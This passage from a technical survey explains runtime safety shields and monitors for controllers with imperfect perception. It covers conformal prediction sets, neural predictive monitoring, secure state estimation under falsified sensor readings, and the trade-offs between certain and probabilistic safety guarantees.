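| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One belief, from average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Bounds on all beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Random sample of beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |

A set-based shield blocked nearly every taxiing run from the start and got stuck in 98 to 99 percent of the grid runs. The method worked well in the similar maze of Carr and colleagues, and the grid's noisier readings may explain the difference.

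The bounds prevented more failures than a single belief did, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose lower bound is very weak over 20 steps. In taxiing, the bounds and the random sample differed too little for 200 runs to show which is better. The bounds took too long to calculate for two larger models, with 82 and 344 states, and sampling has no proven guarantee.

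Getting stuck counts as a separate outcome because these shields have no fallback that is always permitted. The highway monitor never blocks braking, so its car always has a permitted action. Stopping might serve the same purpose for a taxiing aircraft, but the model would have to include it.

### Conformal sets and learned monitors

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to compute an error bound that holds with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a neural network estimates distances from camera images, and an engineer compares 99 estimates with the true values. If the 95th smallest error is 2 metres, a new estimate will be within 2 metres of the true distance with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided that the new image comes from the same source as the 99 test images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*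 (2025) uses conformal prediction to compute a set of possible states, and its shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts a set of positions for each of a person's joints and passes these sets to a robot's safety shield.

The 95 percent is an average over all the test images. Suppose 95 percent of them show easy scenes, where the set always contains the true state, and 5 percent show hard scenes, where it does so only 20 percent of the time. The average is then 96 percent, but a controller that drives mostly through hard scenes gets a correct set in little more than 20 percent of cases. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals avoid this problem because they have a separate error rate for each state. Fog that changes the error rates would still invalidate both methods.

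In a taxiing comparison by Scarbro and Mangal, the conformal shield had the lowest failure rate, 12.5 percent, but got stuck in 85.5 percent of runs. The shield with bounds on beliefs failed in 32 percent of runs and got stuck in 46 percent. At the settings that completed the most runs safely, the conformal shield completed 25 percent and the single-belief shield completed 38 percent.

The monitor can also be a neural network. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, train networks to predict from a series of noisy readings whether the system will become unsafe within a given time. Estimating the hidden states first usually worked better than predicting danger directly from the readings. For most of their six simulated systems, more than 99 percent of the predictions were correct. Conformal prediction adds to each prediction a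 set that can contain "safe", "unsafe" or both, and a further check rejects uncertain predictions. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover consecutive readings from one run, because they depend on one another, but Cairoli and colleagues found that the sets were still correct about as often as intended. However, 99 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how a network performs in rare situations, as the highway network's crashes showed.

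### Readings falsified on purpose

Error rates don't help if someone falsifies readings, because that person can choose when the errors happen. But a monitor can still work if enough other sensors are unaffected.

Suppose a tank has several exact level gauges, and at most one gives false readings. With two gauges, a disagreement shows that one is false but not which. With three, at least two agree, and the level they show is correct. In general, finding the true level despite q false gauges takes at least 2q + 1 gauges. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) gives the corresponding limit for sensors of any kind: nobody can reliably reconstruct the state if half or more of the sensors are false.

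Counting how many false sensors a system can tolerate is harder when the sensors measure different things. Suppose a car has two position sensors and ten speedometers. If one position sensor is off by a constant distance, it contradicts the other, and the speedometers can't show which is right because both series of positions imply the same speed. The car therefore can't tolerate even one false sensor, although it has twelve.

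The general condition is that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. This is enough because, if two states each match the readings of all but at most q sensors, then at most 2q sensors fail to match one or both states. The remaining sensors match both states and also determine the state, so the two states are the same. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) adds that such a system can detect false readings from up to 2q sensors, even though it can correct only q.

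*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* applies the 2q condition to the switch between a learned controller and its fallback. Its monitor lets the learned controller run inside a chosen region and switches to the fallback only once the system has left that region. This monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the sensors meet the 2q condition, assuming a linear model, exact readings, a fixed set of at most q false sensors and no delay in switching. The "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller could bring the system into the states that the sensors fail to distinguish.

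A second theorem weakens the condition by requiring the monitor to determine only the quantities that decide whether the system is safe, rather than the whole state. If the car's safety requirement is just a speed limit, all twelve sensors are useful, because speed can also be worked out from positions. Any two sensors are enough to determine the speed, so any ten can be removed, and the car therefore tolerates five false sensors instead of none. In the paper's model of six radio cells with eight measurements, the monitor tolerates one false measurement if it needs the load of every cell, two if only one cell matters for safety, and three if only the total load matters. There was no gain when the requirement involved three cells.

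Sensors that outsiders cannot influence help even more. If they determine the safety-relevant quantities on their own, the monitor can tolerate false readings from any number of the other sensors. But the calculated number of false sensors it can tolerate is very sensitive to model error. In the paper's tests, a model error of a fraction of a percent changed this number by a factor of three. The paper therefore recommends reporting, along with this number, how clearly the remaining sensors determine the state.

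If the sensors don't meet the condition, the monitor can switch to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings lies outside the chosen region. With exact readings, this keeps the system safe, but it lets false readings cause unnecessary switches. The controller for the two aircraft was similarly cautious when it allowed for every possible intruder speed.

### Redundant sensors with ordinary errors

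Real gauges are not exact. Suppose that three gauges read 0.60, 0.64 and 0.90, that at most one reading is falsified, and that every unfalsified reading is within Δ = 0.05 of the true level. Only levels from 0.59 to 0.65 are within 0.05 of at least two readings, so the true level must be in that range.

At least one of any two gauges is not falsified, so any level consistent with two gauges is within 2Δ of the true level. A monitor can therefore use such a level as a reading with an error bound of 0.1, whatever the falsified gauge shows. The tank then has to fill more slowly, as it would with a larger Δ. *On Redundant Observability* gives a method for more general linear systems, and it also assumes bounded noise. If the noise is unbounded, the 2q condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety with certainty.

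The same idea can protect against a neural network that misreads a camera image, because the proof doesn't depend on why a reading is false. Three cameras, each with its own network, would be enough to tolerate one mistaken network. But if the networks learned from similar images, two or all three may miss the same obstacle, and the majority would then be wrong.

### Certain and probable guarantees

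| Method | Main assumption about the readings | Guarantee if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction with a fixed Δ | no error exceeds Δ | the system is safe at every accepted reading |
| Set of possible states | the model includes every possible reading | permitted actions never lead to an unsafe state |
| Intervals for error rates | the true rates lie in the intervals | the system is safe for H steps with probability at least (β·γ)^H |
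| Conformal set | new readings resemble the test data | each set contains the true state with a chosen probability |
| Redundant sensors | at most q are false and the rest are exact | the monitor can determine what it needs to know |

A guarantee without probabilities isn't necessarily stronger in practice, because its assumption that errors stay within a bound Δ may be uncertain. Suppose a car takes ten readings per second for an hour, and its engineer wants a 99.9 percent chance that no error exceeds Δ. Without further assumptions about how the errors are related, the engineer must show that the chance of a larger error is at most one in 36 million per reading. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 108 million independent images with no such error.

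The interval method has the same problem. At ten decisions per second and a β of 0.95, its guarantee falls below 1 percent after nine seconds. It does show how much safety the available data can support. The actual risk may be much lower, because both calculations treat every mistake as if it led to an accident, while most mistakes do no harm if the next reading corrects them in time.

An engineer who wants a guarantee for a whole trip may do better to keep camera data out of the monitor. The learned controller can still use the images, while the monitor checks the controller's decisions with a distance sensor that has a fixed error bound. At worst, a misread image then leads the controller to propose a bad action, which the monitor rejects. But the distance sensor must also detect every obstacle, which the laser on the VeriPhy robot couldn't guarantee.
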